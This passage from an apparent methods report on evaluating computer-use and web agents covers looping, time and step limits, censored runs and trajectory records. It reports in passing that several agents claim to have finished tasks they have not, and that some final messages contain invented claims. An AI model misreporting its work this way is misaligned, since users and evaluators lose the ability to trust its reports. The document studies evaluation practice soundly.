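Small agents still loop often. *BrowserForge* sorted 100 runs of its agent by how they ended. Click loops accounted for 29%, and "back loops", in which the agent pressed the browser's back button at least three times, for another 22%. Pressing "back" three times can be sensible, so the second figure may be too high. In Lee and Choi's tests, about 30% of the steps taken by two Qwen models repeated the previous step. A third model, OpenCUA-7B, repeated only 7% of its steps, but it more often stopped too early and claimed to have finished.

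*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. The researchers tested 11 models on 169 tasks in ten phone apps, including TikTok and a map app. Each model attempted every task twice, once with brief instructions and once with detailed ones, for a total of 3,718 runs of up to 15 actions each. For each app, the researchers mapped the screens and the actions that lead from one to another. An AI evaluator then used video of each run to place every step on the map. An agent was in a loop if, for example, it kept moving back and forth between the same two screens. Human experts checked a 10% sample of the step labels.

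About half of all runs contained a loop. Loops appeared in about 65% of failed runs, compared with 21% of successful runs with detailed instructions and 27% of successful runs with brief ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64%, but in the runs where it looped, the loops took up 39% of its steps with detailed instructions and 47% with brief ones.

Looping may no longer be the main reason the strongest agents fail. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) combined Claude Opus 4.6 with a component for breaking loops and another for checking whether the task was complete. The system reached 77.5% on OSWorld, and it most often failed by claiming to have finished when it had not. The OSWorld 2.0 paper groups leading agents' failures on long tasks into five kinds, such as losing track of information and not checking their work, and looping is not one of them. An evaluator testing a strong agent should therefore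 expect fewer endless runs and more in which the agent wrongly claims to have finished.

An evaluator who stops a strong agent as soon as it repeats itself will sometimes record a failure for a run that would have succeeded. The figures from Zhang and colleagues imply that 312 of the 1,893 runs with a loop, or about one in six, still succeeded. Lee and Choi found a similar rate, 18%, even though the agents, tasks and definitions were different.

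## Run length and late correct answers

Ending a run because the agent repeats itself is risky, so evaluators also use time limits. The usual argument for a short limit is that agents "succeed quickly and fail slowly". If most correct answers arrive early, a run still going after 15 minutes has probably failed, and stopping it loses few correct answers. Averages from several studies fit this claim, but they are weak evidence about any particular run, and some newer agents need 15 minutes even when they are on track to succeed.

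### Where the phrase comes from

Song and colleagues quote the phrase when they discuss run times on BearCubs, and credit it to *AssistantBench* (2024), a benchmark of 214 time-consuming web tasks. *AssistantBench* mentions it briefly as one reason for stopping the agents after 30 steps, and cites *SWE-agent* (2024). SWE-agent fixes software bugs by typing commands, without viewing a screen.

Using GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent fixed 12.5% of the 2,294 bugs in its main test. Its successful runs took a median of 12 steps and cost $1.21, while its failed runs took a mean of 21 steps and cost $2.52. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because a few very long runs can raise a mean without moving a median much.

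The figures on the cost budget, which ended runs much as a time limit does, are more useful. Of the successful runs, 93% finished within the budget, compared with 69% of all runs. Given the overall success rate, this implies that SWE-agent succeeded in about 17% of the runs that stayed within the budget and about 3% of those that used it up. The researchers suspected that a larger budget would not help much, but they were guessing about what would have happened after the cut-off.

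*AssistantBench* reports a different pattern in web agents, which it calls failing "fast or slow". The accuracy of its own agent, SPA, was near zero in runs of fewer than five steps, peaked at around ten steps, and fell back to near zero above 15. An evaluator could have stopped every SPA run at step 16 and lost almost no correct answers. But SPA dates from 2024 and had an accuracy of 11%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful agent in the OSWorld 2.0 paper, averages 190 steps per task when it takes one action at a time, so a rule based on SPA would stop it less than a tenth of the way through an average run.

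### Operator on Online-Mind2Web

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged each run. For three of the agents (Operator, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and the open-source Browser Use), failed tasks took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones.

The researchers also compared each agent with a person doing the same tasks:

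> *E* = average of (agent's steps ÷ person's steps), over the tasks that the agent completed

An agent that works as directly as a person scores 1. Operator scored 2.6, while the other agents scored around 1.0. On challenging tasks, Operator took up to 44 minutes, almost three times its time limit on BearCubs.

Operator was also the most successful of the six, completing 61.3% of the tasks. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four about 30% each. Since *E* leaves out failed tasks, the 2.6 describes runs in which Operator succeeded, and succeeded slowly. (Slowness was no guarantee of success, though: Claude came close to Operator's result with far fewer steps.)

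### Why failed runs take longer

An agent's failed runs might be longer than its successful ones for at least three reasons, which have different implications for a time limit.

Failed runs may take more steps because the agent is looping. Xue and colleagues attribute the extra steps mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups. *413K Agent Traces Analyzed*, a blog post about coding agents, supports the link between repetition and failure. It pairs successful and failed runs on the same bug, so the bug's difficulty cannot explain the difference between them. Runs in which the agent repeated identical commands early on were still more likely to fail. If looping fully explains the extra steps, a short limit does little harm.

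Hard tasks take longer even when everything goes well, and they are also more likely to end in failure, so failed runs would be longer on average even if no agent ever looped. People show the same pattern in the BearCubs human baseline, where correct answers took an average of 4 minutes 24 seconds and wrong ones 5 minutes 44 seconds. People spent 2 minutes 14 seconds on questions they found easy and 10 minutes 52 seconds on hard ones.

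On OSWorld 2.0, the agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 21% of the tasks that take a skilled person under half an hour, but on none of those that take more than two hours. Success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

A long run can mean that the agent is checking its work. Operator often went back over the requirements of a task and corrected filters that it had missed or set wrongly. ChatGPT Agent usually found the right page quickly on BearCubs but sometimes checked the information against other sources before answering. An evaluator who stops such a run may discard an answer that the agent has already found.

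*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) shows how much task difficulty can distort a comparison of run lengths. The study analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 bugs. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when the study compared runs on the same bug, using the 416 bugs that some agents had fixed and others had not, the successful runs were longer on 63% of the bugs and averaged 44.0 steps, against 39.6 for the failed runs.

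This doesn't mean that longer runs are better. The second comparison holds the bug constant but not the agent, and the stronger agents may take more steps on everything. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing tended to fix more bugs, which fits the idea of a careful agent, but one agent fixed 78% of the bugs with almost no testing. Each agent also attempted each bug only once, so the data cannot show whether an agent does better on the same bug when it takes longer.

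Run length can reveal little about how an agent worked. On the same one-line bug, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and GPT-4 took 36, both in SWE-agent. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and tested it several times. GPT-4 edited the code repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Someone could have told the two runs apart by reading the actions, but not from the run time alone.

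### The chance of success from minute 15

Even if an agent's failed runs are much longer on average, a run that reaches minute 15 may still have a good chance. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks with no time limit:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 50 of 5 minutes, 10 of 20 minutes | 60 of 7.5 minutes |
| Failed runs | 30 of 10 minutes, 10 of 40 minutes | 40 of 17.5 minutes |
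| Average successful run | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Average failed run | 17.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Still going at minute 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Of these, later successful | 10 | 0 |

The agents have the same success rate and the same averages, and both fail slowly. But half of Agent A's runs that are still going at minute 15 will succeed, compared with none of Agent B's. The evaluator needs to know this:

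> chance of success from minute 15 = runs that succeed after minute 15 ÷ all runs that last beyond minute 15

Raising the limit from 15 to 20 minutes would add 100 minutes of watching for either agent. The evaluator would get ten more correct answers from Agent A and no more from Agent B.

Estimating the chance of a late correct answer requires letting runs continue past the time limit. BearCubs cannot provide this estimate for Operator because the researchers closed every Operator session by about minute 15. This cutoff also makes the times of Operator's unanswered runs poor evidence that failure is slow. Song and colleagues point out that Proxy and Operator left far more questions unanswered once a run had passed ten minutes, but this is partly a result of the procedure, since a run without an answer lasts until someone ends it. Wrong answers allow a fairer comparison because the agent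 decided when to give them. Operator's wrong answers took only about a minute longer than its correct ones.

### Evidence on late answers

Song and colleagues gave ChatGPT Agent 45 minutes because it "may answer questions correctly after 15 minutes". They did not publish how many of its correct answers came that late. Its 73 correct answers took 9 minutes 16 seconds on average, or about 676 minutes in total. At most 45 of them can have taken more than 15 minutes, since 46 would exceed that total. So a 15-minute limit might have left ChatGPT Agent's score at 65.8% or, in the most extreme case, reduced it to about 25%, close to Operator's 23.4%. The score would probably have been much nearer 65.8%, but confirming this would require the individual run times.

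In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a limit more directly. Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. Agents attempt each task twice, once on the normal website and once with an added obstacle, such as a slow network or a message that falsely reports a successful save. Each run had a limit of 40 actions and a time limit of 600 to 1,200 seconds, depending on the model.

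The researchers took 36 failed Claude Opus runs that had reached the 40-action limit and reran the tasks with limits of 60 actions and 2,400 seconds. Eight (22%) succeeded and 28 failed again. That success rate is too high to call the original runs hopeless, although with only 36 runs the true rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 38%.

Some of the eight successes may not be due to the extra time, because results vary between runs. Rerunning the same 36 tasks with the original limit would show how many successes come from a second attempt alone. Resuming the stopped runs would be better still, but few set-ups allow it.

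The 40-action limit ended only 0.87% of runs. If 22% of those would otherwise have succeeded, the limit lowered the overall success rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The time limit may have had a larger effect. On the tasks with obstacles, Claude Opus 4.7 declared itself finished in only about 65% of its runs, so the time limit or technical errors probably ended many of the rest.

The same 22% would affect the score far more on BearCubs, where 29 of Operator's 111 runs ended without an answer. About six of those runs would have ended in correct answers, raising Operator's score from 23.4% to 28.8%. This is only an illustration, because Operator is a different and older agent, but it shows that a time limit's effect on the score depends on how many runs reach the limit as well as on their chance of success.

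Most of the strong agents in BreakingWeb stopped too soon, so they rarely reached a limit. Four of the six agents that worked from a text version of each page declared themselves finished in 99–100% of the runs with obstacles. In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified across all six, the agent declared that it had finished when a required change was missing. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to a shop, received a false confirmation, and stopped at step 5 without checking the order. Yin and colleagues doubt that more steps would help these agents.

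Three other agents worked only from screenshots, which is closer to how a computer-use agent such as Operator works. They declared themselves finished in just 38–51% of the runs with obstacles. In most of the classified failures for two of the three, the agent performed the same action at least five times in a row. "Fail slowly" therefore still describes some agents in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 appear in both groups, so the difference can come from how the agent sees the page.

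### Results by step limit

The OSWorld 2.0 paper compares limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks at each limit.

An analysis of how runs failed at the 500-step limit helps explain why. A language model labelled the runs, and people checked the labels. One label marked runs substantially limited by a lack of steps or time.

| | Tasks completed | Average actions per run | Runs limited by steps or time |
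|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14 of 108 | 150 | 1 of 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 108 | 253 | 13 of 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 of 107 | 318 | 26 of 108 |
| MiniMax M3 | 5 of 108 | 327 | 34 of 108 |

GPT-5.5 nearly always stopped on its own, so a higher limit would have made little difference. Claude Opus 4.7 completed about as many tasks but ran out of steps or time in almost a quarter of its runs. A test of GPT-5.5 alone would suggest that 150 steps are enough for these tasks, but that limit would cut off many Opus runs.

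The last column does not show how many of the runs that reached the limit would have succeeded without it. Many were probably going badly, since MiniMax M3 reached the limit most often, completed the fewest tasks, and was labeled for loops or repeated failed attempts at recovery in 95% of its runs. However, Opus received the same label in 91% of its runs, including most of those in which it succeeded or came close.

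### More effort and more time

Aggarwal and colleagues measured how long one of the strongest 2026 agents takes. On 50 tasks from the older OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% at low reasoning effort, with an average of about 90 seconds per task. On 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, it needed much longer:

| Reasoning effort on OSWorld 2.0 | Score | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| High | 75.0% | 914 seconds (15:14) |
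| Highest | 76.9% | 1,237 seconds (20:37) |

These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they are not comparable with the 14% of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed in full. A time limit that suits one set of tasks can be useless on another. Fifteen minutes is ten times Astra's average run time on OSWorld, but on OSWorld 2.0 it is below the average at either setting. Given the high scores on OSWorld 2.0, a 15-minute limit would almost certainly cut off many runs that were going well.

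The runs compared in the table used different effort settings from the first action onwards, so the 1.9-percentage-point difference does not measure the value of five more minutes. A time limit only determines when the evaluator closes the session. If a run ends by itself at minute 8, the result is the same with a limit of 15 minutes or 45, unless the agent knew about the limit and planned around it. To measure the value of more time, an evaluator has to keep the effort the same and change only the limit, as OSWorld 2.0 did with GPT-5.5.

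The 1.9-point difference is also small. It equals one more completed task out of 52, and Astra's score on OSWorld varied by about as much when Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the test with the same settings.

Higher effort has uneven effects on other agents too. On OSWorld 2.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.3% at low effort and 59.9% at medium. High effort added only 0.2 points and took 49% more time. On the older OSWorld, more effort shortened Gemini 3 Flash Preview's runs.

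Under a fixed time limit, more effort can raise a score if better decisions lead to a correct answer sooner. It can also lower the score, for example when an agent that would otherwise have answered correctly at minute 14 is still checking its work when the evaluator closes the session at minute 15.

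## Choosing and reporting a time limit

The time limit is part of what a test measures, because an agent that needs 16 minutes to answer a question fails under a 15-minute limit and passes under a 20-minute one. A BearCubs score is the share of questions answered correctly within 15 minutes for three of the computer-use agents, but within 45 minutes for ChatGPT Agent. In XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0%, depending on its step limit.

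### Accuracy and watching time

Two quantities describe what a time limit *T* does to a test:

> *A*(*T*) = runs that give a correct answer within time *T* ÷ all runs
>
> *W*(*T*) = sum over all runs of min(run length, *T*)

*A*(*T*) is the agent's score with limit *T*, and *W*(*T*) is the time an evaluator spends watching. Raising the limit by a minute adds at most a minute of watching for each run still going, and increases the score only through correct answers that arrive in that minute.

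Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on five tasks with a 15-minute limit. The agent answers two tasks correctly, one after 3 minutes and the other after 12, and answers a third incorrectly after 6 minutes. It reaches the limit on the other two without answering.

| Limit | *A*(*T*) | *W*(*T*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% | 23 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 20% | 39 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 40% | 51 minutes |
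| 20 minutes | 40–80% | 51–61 minutes |

The last row contains ranges because the 15-minute limit stopped two runs before they produced an answer. The evaluator knows that these runs would have lasted longer, but not how much longer or how they would have ended. Statisticians call this right-censoring. With timed records, an evaluator can work out the score for any shorter limit without running the agent again, but a longer limit requires new runs.

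An evaluator who stops a run because the agent is looping also censors it at that minute. Proxy's unanswered runs on BearCubs averaged about 11 minutes, so the evaluators probably stopped some of them well before minute 15. If so, Proxy's published score is a minimum for what it could have scored in 15 minutes.

*A*(*T*) cannot fall as *T* grows if the agent's first answer ends the run, but it can fall if the evaluator judges the work the agent leaves at the end. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. On an aircraft design task, some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

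McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, plot the same kind of curve against tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. An evaluator who has a score at only one budget cannot tell whether a larger budget would raise it much. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a curve can flatten because of another cap, such as a limit on turns. In a manual test, a strict loop rule could have the same effect.

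### What BearCubs' averages can show

Song and colleagues recorded the time taken on every question but published only averages. Readers therefore cannot plot *A*(*T*) for any of the agents, though they can use the averages to put bounds on it.

If Operator's time limit had been 10 minutes instead of 15, its runs would have taken between 2.2 and 4.3 fewer hours in total. Its 29 unanswered runs lasted 14:37 on average, so stopping them at 10 minutes would have saved an average of at least 4:37 per run, or 2.2 hours in total. If some of those runs were shorter than 10 minutes, the saving would have been larger, because the others must have been longer to produce the same average. The upper bound is 4.3 hours because all of Operator's runs together took 13.0 hours, and cutting a run of at most 15 minutes to 10 saves at most a third of it.

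The drawback of a ten-minute limit is that it could have excluded up to seven of Operator's 26 correct answers. Those 26 answers took 2:59 on average, or about 78 minutes in total, and eight answers of more than ten minutes each would have taken over 80 minutes. Operator's score would therefore have been between 17.1% and 23.4%. It would probably have been close to 23.4%, because if seven answers had taken more than ten minutes each, the other 19 would have averaged less than 25 seconds.

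The second case is ChatGPT Agent. By the same kind of calculation, at most 45 of its 73 answers could have come after 15 minutes, so its score with a 15-minute limit would be between 25.2% and 65.8%.

The lower end is impossible in practice, because it leaves about three seconds for each of the other 28 correct answers. Some extra information narrows the range a little:

- The correct answers averaged 6:29 on text-based questions and 13:15 on multimodal ones. Doing the sum separately for each type allows at most 44 late answers, for a score of at least 26.1%.
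- If no correct answer took less than two minutes, at most 39 were late, and the score is at least 30.6%.

That still leaves a range of 35 points. The multimodal average is close enough to 15 minutes that the shorter limit could well have cut off a good share of those answers, but all 30 may instead have arrived at around 13 minutes. Finding out would require the 73 individual times.

### One limit or several

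Song and colleagues gave ChatGPT Agent three times as long as Operator, and reported that it scored 42.4 points higher. The bounds show how far the unequal limits could have affected that comparison:

| Limit for both agents | Operator | ChatGPT Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 23.4% | 26.1–65.8% | 3–42 points |
| 45 minutes | 23.4–49.5% | 65.8% | 16–42 points |

Operator's upper figure is the score it would have if all 29 of its unanswered runs had ended in correct answers. ChatGPT Agent still scores higher, so the unequal limits did not affect the ranking. They may have exaggerated the improvement, because the difference could be at most 42 points under either shared limit.

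With a single time limit, every score measures success within the same amount of time. Someone willing to wait 15 minutes will not wait 45 just because the agent is slow. A single limit also keeps the evaluator from giving more time to a favoured agent. ChatGPT Agent got 45 minutes because it might reach correct answers late, but the same was true of Operator.

Separate time limits are useful because agents work at very different speeds, and a slower agent is not necessarily less capable. When Yin and colleagues tested agents on BreakingWeb, the median run took 61 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini and 692 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A shared ten-minute limit would have cut off more than half of Sonnet's runs and very few of GPT-5.4 mini's, although Sonnet succeeded more often (39.2% against 24.2%). Delays can also come from the companies hosting a model, so Yin and colleagues set a 40-minute limit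 for two models with publicly available weights to keep slow responses from ending a run.

Giving every agent the same limit isn't neutral either, because the length of the limit can decide which agent wins. Cole and colleagues ran six models with limits from 1/128 of the full time up to the full time. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points with the full time.

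Giving each agent its own time limit does little harm when the evaluator compares each agent only with itself. Yin and colleagues set the limit to suit each model, but kept it the same with and without the added obstacles. Evaluators can also keep agents comparable by setting the limit for each task. Li and Waldo gave longer tasks more time, regardless of the agent.

The best way to compare agents is to give them all the longest limit and also report their scores at shorter ones. BearCubs could have done the second part without any extra runs, by publishing ChatGPT Agent's score at minute 15 next to its score at minute 45.

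### The human testers' limit

Participants in the BearCubs human baseline could give up after 15 minutes but did not have to. The longest attempt took 27 minutes and 24 seconds, and at least one other took more than 24 minutes.

A person who felt close to the answer at minute 15 could therefore carry on, while Operator could not, so the human score of 84.7% may include answers that took longer than 15 minutes. By the same arithmetic as before, at most 27 of the 94 correct human answers did, which puts the human score at 15 minutes between 60.4% and 84.7%. Even at 60.4%, people did much better than Operator. The comparison with ChatGPT Agent is less clear, because the agent scored 65.8% with a fixed limit of 45 minutes, while the people chose when to stop.

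Letting testers give up is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether people can answer the questions at all. For a comparison at a particular time limit, testers should keep working until that limit, and the evaluator should record when they gave each answer.

### Clock, steps, tokens and cost

A limit can also apply to something other than time:

| Limit on | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
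| Clock time | Matches the user's wait and the evaluator's hours | Depends on servers and network speed |
| Steps | Slow servers do not affect it | Agents count steps differently, and long thinking is free |
| Tokens | Tracks how much the model reads and writes | Many products do not show them, and counting rules differ |
| Cost | Matches what a developer pays | Prices change, and a subscription has no price per run |

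Token limits and cost limits can favour different agents. With the full time on *OWE-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of 211 million tokens per attempt and cost $105, while GPT-6 Astra used 89 million and cost $235. If the limits were gradually lowered, the token limit would cut off Fable first and the cost limit would cut off Astra first.

The effect of a token limit also depends on how the evaluator counts tokens. Agents repeatedly send the model text that it has already processed, and providers usually charge less for this "cached" input. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which gave each agent 10 hours and 5 million tokens, counted cached input at a tenth of the normal rate and output at double. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counted cached input in full. It argues that on a logarithmic scale the choice moves the performance curve sideways without changing its shape. That is fine for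 comparing curves, but when the limit is fixed, the choice changes which runs finish within the limit.

Scores are hardest to compare when agents have different kinds of limit. On Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues allowed three open-source agents 25 steps, to control the cost of repeated actions. They allowed 50 steps for Claude Computer Use 3.7, also to save money, and turned off its extended reasoning. They stated no limit for Operator, which they had to run through its web page and which often produced more than 100 screenshots per run. The scores follow the same order, with Operator five points ahead of Claude and both far above the three agents with 25 steps.

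The limits are unlikely to explain the whole difference. People needed ten steps or fewer for about three-quarters of the tasks, so 25 steps left plenty of room on most of them. The five-point gap between Claude and Operator is more doubtful, because it is only 15 tasks out of 300. If Claude reached its limit on 15 tasks that it would otherwise have completed, the two agents would have scored the same without that limit. The number of runs that reached each limit would show whether this is plausible.

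For manual runs, clock time is the best choice of the four because it is the only one a tester can measure on every product, and it directly controls the evaluator's workload. Where the product shows steps, the tester should record them too, since they help distinguish a slow server from an agent that took a long route.

### Agents that know the limit

Evaluators who apply a shorter limit to old records assume that the agent would have behaved the same way under it. This can be badly wrong if the agent is told how long it has.

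Cole and colleagues tested the effect of a stated time limit by telling Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four hours or eight, with the task and tools unchanged. It scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges when told it had eight hours. No run reached its limit, and about four-fifths of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. When told it had four hours, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after about one. Truncating the eight-hour runs at four hours after the fact would have left most of them unchanged, and so missed most of the effect.

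Models respond differently to time limits. Claude Fable 5.2 used 82–88% of its time at every limit, while GPT-6 Astra worked until the time was nearly up. On the aircraft task, GLM-5.3 worked as long and scored as well when told it had eight hours as when told it had sixteen.

These were engineering tasks lasting hours, and the effect may be smaller for a short question about a web page. Evaluators can also easily avoid it by not telling the agent its limit. The standard BearCubs prompt does not mention a time limit, so the agents had no obvious reason to pace themselves, and evaluators can fairly apply shorter limits to their times. An evaluator who tells the agent its limit needs a separate set of runs for each limit.

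### A procedure

The following steps suit a manual test of one or more agents. All of them have drawbacks.

1. Run a pilot with a generous limit, such as 20 tasks at 45 minutes each, and look at when the correct answers arrive. McFadyen and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a budget is large enough: compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and call the remaining growth weak if it is below one point per tenfold increase. That is too strict for a small benchmark. With 111 questions, a single correct answer in the second half of the limit already counts as three points per tenfold increase.

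A pilot is also too small to prove that late answers are rare, so it can show that a limit is much too short but not that it is long enough. About a quarter of Operator's BearCubs runs ended without an answer, so a 20-task pilot would produce about five such runs. If all five still failed when given 45 minutes, the true success rate of such runs could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Getting that upper bound below 10% would take 29 failures in a row, as many unanswered runs as Operator had in the entire test.

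2. Fix the limit before the main test, so that nobody can choose the one that gives the most pleasing result. Write down when the clock starts, whether it keeps running while the agent waits for the user, and what happens to unfinished work. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, records a timeout even if the agent has already saved a submission, whereas Yin and colleagues give full credit if the agent has completed the task by the time the limit stops it.

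New agents can make a fixed time limit obsolete. Holding ChatGPT Agent strictly to the original 15 minutes might have hidden much of what it could do. When this happens, an evaluator should extend the limit but still report the score at the old one.

3. Keep the loop rule separate from the time limit, and record the minute and the reason whenever it ends a run. Any such rule will end some runs that would have succeeded, and with Operator it saved the evaluators very little time. If the evaluator can do something else while the agent works, it is better to note when the loop seems to begin and let the run continue. The notes then show how often the rule would have been right.

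4. Report timeouts as an outcome of their own, apart from wrong answers, loops and crashes. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) shows how much a single score can hide. The researchers took runs in which an agent had searched its stored memory exactly twice, and repeated them with a higher step limit. For one model, the success rate rose by only 1.7 points. But wrong answers within the search budget fell from 38.5% of runs to 9.6%, and runs that went over the budget rose from none to 37.7%.

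A user who has waited 15 minutes for nothing may not care about the distinction between a timeout and any other failure, and a developer could use it to argue that timeouts should not count. The main score should therefore count timeouts as failures, with the number of timeouts reported next to it.

5. Publish the length and outcome of every run, along with the curve of *A*(*T*). For BearCubs this would be a table of 111 rows per agent. Some benchmarks publish a simpler version. *TML-Bench* reports results at 4, 10 and 20 minutes. *Timely Machine* (2026) sets limits at 0.75, 1, 2 and 3 times a baseline on its reasoning tests and averages the accuracy, which gives a convenient single number but conceals whether an agent is better with little time or with a lot.

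For the reasons above, the curve is valid only for agents that did not adapt to the limit. It is also rough when each task is run only once, because a jump of two or three points between minutes 12 and 15 may come from two or three lucky runs.

6. Rerun a sample of the timeouts with a much longer limit, to estimate how many correct answers the original limit cut off. A rerun is a fresh attempt, though, so some successes may be luck. Of the 36 runs that Yin and colleagues repeated, five finished within the original 40 actions. At least three of the eight successes must therefore have needed more actions than the first limit allowed, but the other five may not have. Recording how long each successful rerun took makes it possible to separate the two. On a live product the website or the agent may also have changed since the first attempt, so the reruns should follow within days.

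### When a short limit is worth it

On a small benchmark, a pilot and reruns may take as much time as a short limit saves. A 20-task pilot of Operator at 45 minutes would take about 4.8 hours if its runs followed the same pattern as in the main test. Rerunning ten timeouts at 45 minutes would take up to 7.5 hours more. With the 13.0 hours of the main test, the total could reach about 25 hours. Giving Operator 45 minutes on all 111 questions would take at most 27.6 hours and would produce a complete curve up to minute 45 without a pilot or reruns.

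The short limit is easier to justify on a larger benchmark. Emergence WebVoyager, for example, has 535 tasks. If the same share of runs went unanswered, extending the limit from 15 to 45 minutes could add about 70 hours of watching, while the pilot and the reruns would still take only about 12 hours.

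## What a recorded trajectory lets others check

If an evaluator publishes the length and outcome of every run, readers can work out the score for a shorter time limit. They need the trajectory to check where an answer came from, whether the agent was looping when the evaluator stopped it, and whether the evaluator helped it. How much they can check depends on the kind of record the evaluator kept.

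### What each kind of record preserves

The table goes from the thinnest record to the fullest. Each row assumes that an outsider has only that record.

| Record | Is the answer right? | Where did it come from? | Did the agent loop? | How long was the run? | Did a person help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Product's own summary | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
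| Screen video | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the whole session is in view |
| Screenshots with an action list | Yes | Usually | Yes | In steps only, unless they carry times | Only if the list marks the user's actions |
| Structured log with times, actions, model outputs and versions | Yes | Yes, if it includes what was on the page | Yes, and software can search for loops | Yes | Only if it records who acted |

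The "yes" for a final answer applies to questions with a short, known answer, as on BearCubs.

Unlike a structured log, a video keeps sound and movement, which many BearCubs questions depend on, and a tester can make one without the vendor's help. But the model works from still screenshots, so a pop-up that is obvious in the video may not be in any screenshot the model received. A video also doesn't identify the model version.

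The Lycian question from BearCubs asks how a particular encyclopedia transcribes the character E. Operator wrongly answered "[e]", cited a website called Omniglot, and added that this agreed with the encyclopedia. Song and colleagues saw in the trajectory that Operator had found a copy of the encyclopedia, but left the page at once without looking through the scanned book and used Omniglot instead. Better searching would not have helped, because Operator needed to get better at reading scanned books. A reader who saw only the final answer might have guessed that Operator never found the book.

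Correct answers can also come from poor sources. Song and colleagues traced the source of every correct answer and found that 123 of the four computer-use agents' 129 correct answers came from a reliable source or the one named in the question. For OpenAI's Deep Research, only 25 of 40 did. The other 15 came from a doubtful source or from none, and a grader who saw only the final answers would have given them full credit.

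### How product records differ

Grok 3 DeepSearch, an xAI search tool that cannot operate a screen, averaged 69.8 steps per BearCubs question, while Proxy averaged 6.2. Song and colleagues counted steps differently for the two systems. For Grok, they counted each source it displayed as a step. For Proxy, they used the step count displayed in the session, and its record was only a brief summary. Grok also averaged less than a minute and a half per question, so its steps are hardly comparable to clicks.

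On a question about a tree on a university campus, Deep Research's record listed 46 website visits but gave only the top-level addresses, covering eight sites. A reader can tell that several of those sites were irrelevant, but not which pages the agent opened on the university's own site, or whether it was looping or searching different pages when it visited a site repeatedly.

Song and colleagues object to records with so much detail that the important decisions are hard to find, and to records so brief that they omit those decisions. They suggest that vendors may deliberately shorten records to prevent distillation, the training of a competing model on an agent's output. They respond that anti-distillation methods are supposed to protect a model without making it perform worse, and these agents performed poorly anyway.

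This reply isn't very convincing, because a company can shorten the log it displays without changing how the agent works, so a weak agent can still come with a deliberately short log. The argument about evaluation is better, because nobody outside the company can check a step that the product does not show, whatever the vendor's reason for leaving it out.

### Rescoring Operator's runs with WebJudge

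Testers can still build a usable trajectory when an agent is available only through a web page. Operator had no API when Xue and colleagues tested it on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, so they collected its screenshots and its own descriptions of its actions from the interface. At least two people used this record to label each run a success or a failure, and a third settled disagreements. The record did not include Operator's reasoning, but the labellers could judge the runs without it.

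Xue and colleagues could also test automatic judges on the stored trajectories without running Operator again. They built one called WebJudge, which works in three steps. An example task is to find used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012 on a car website and sort them by highest price.

1. A language model reads the task and lists its key points: used cars, the make, the model years and the sorting.
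2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score at least 3.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the full list of actions and the selected screenshots, and decides between success and failure.

On this task, Operator set the years to 2001–2012. That is a failure under WebJudge's rules, which require a filter to match the request exactly.

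WebJudge ignores the agent's final message. Xue and colleagues found that these messages often contained invented claims. In one run, Browser Use listed cars "near Kentwood", Michigan, that were in Wisconsin and California. Ignoring the message makes sense when the task ends on a web page, but it would not work for BearCubs, where the message contains the answer.

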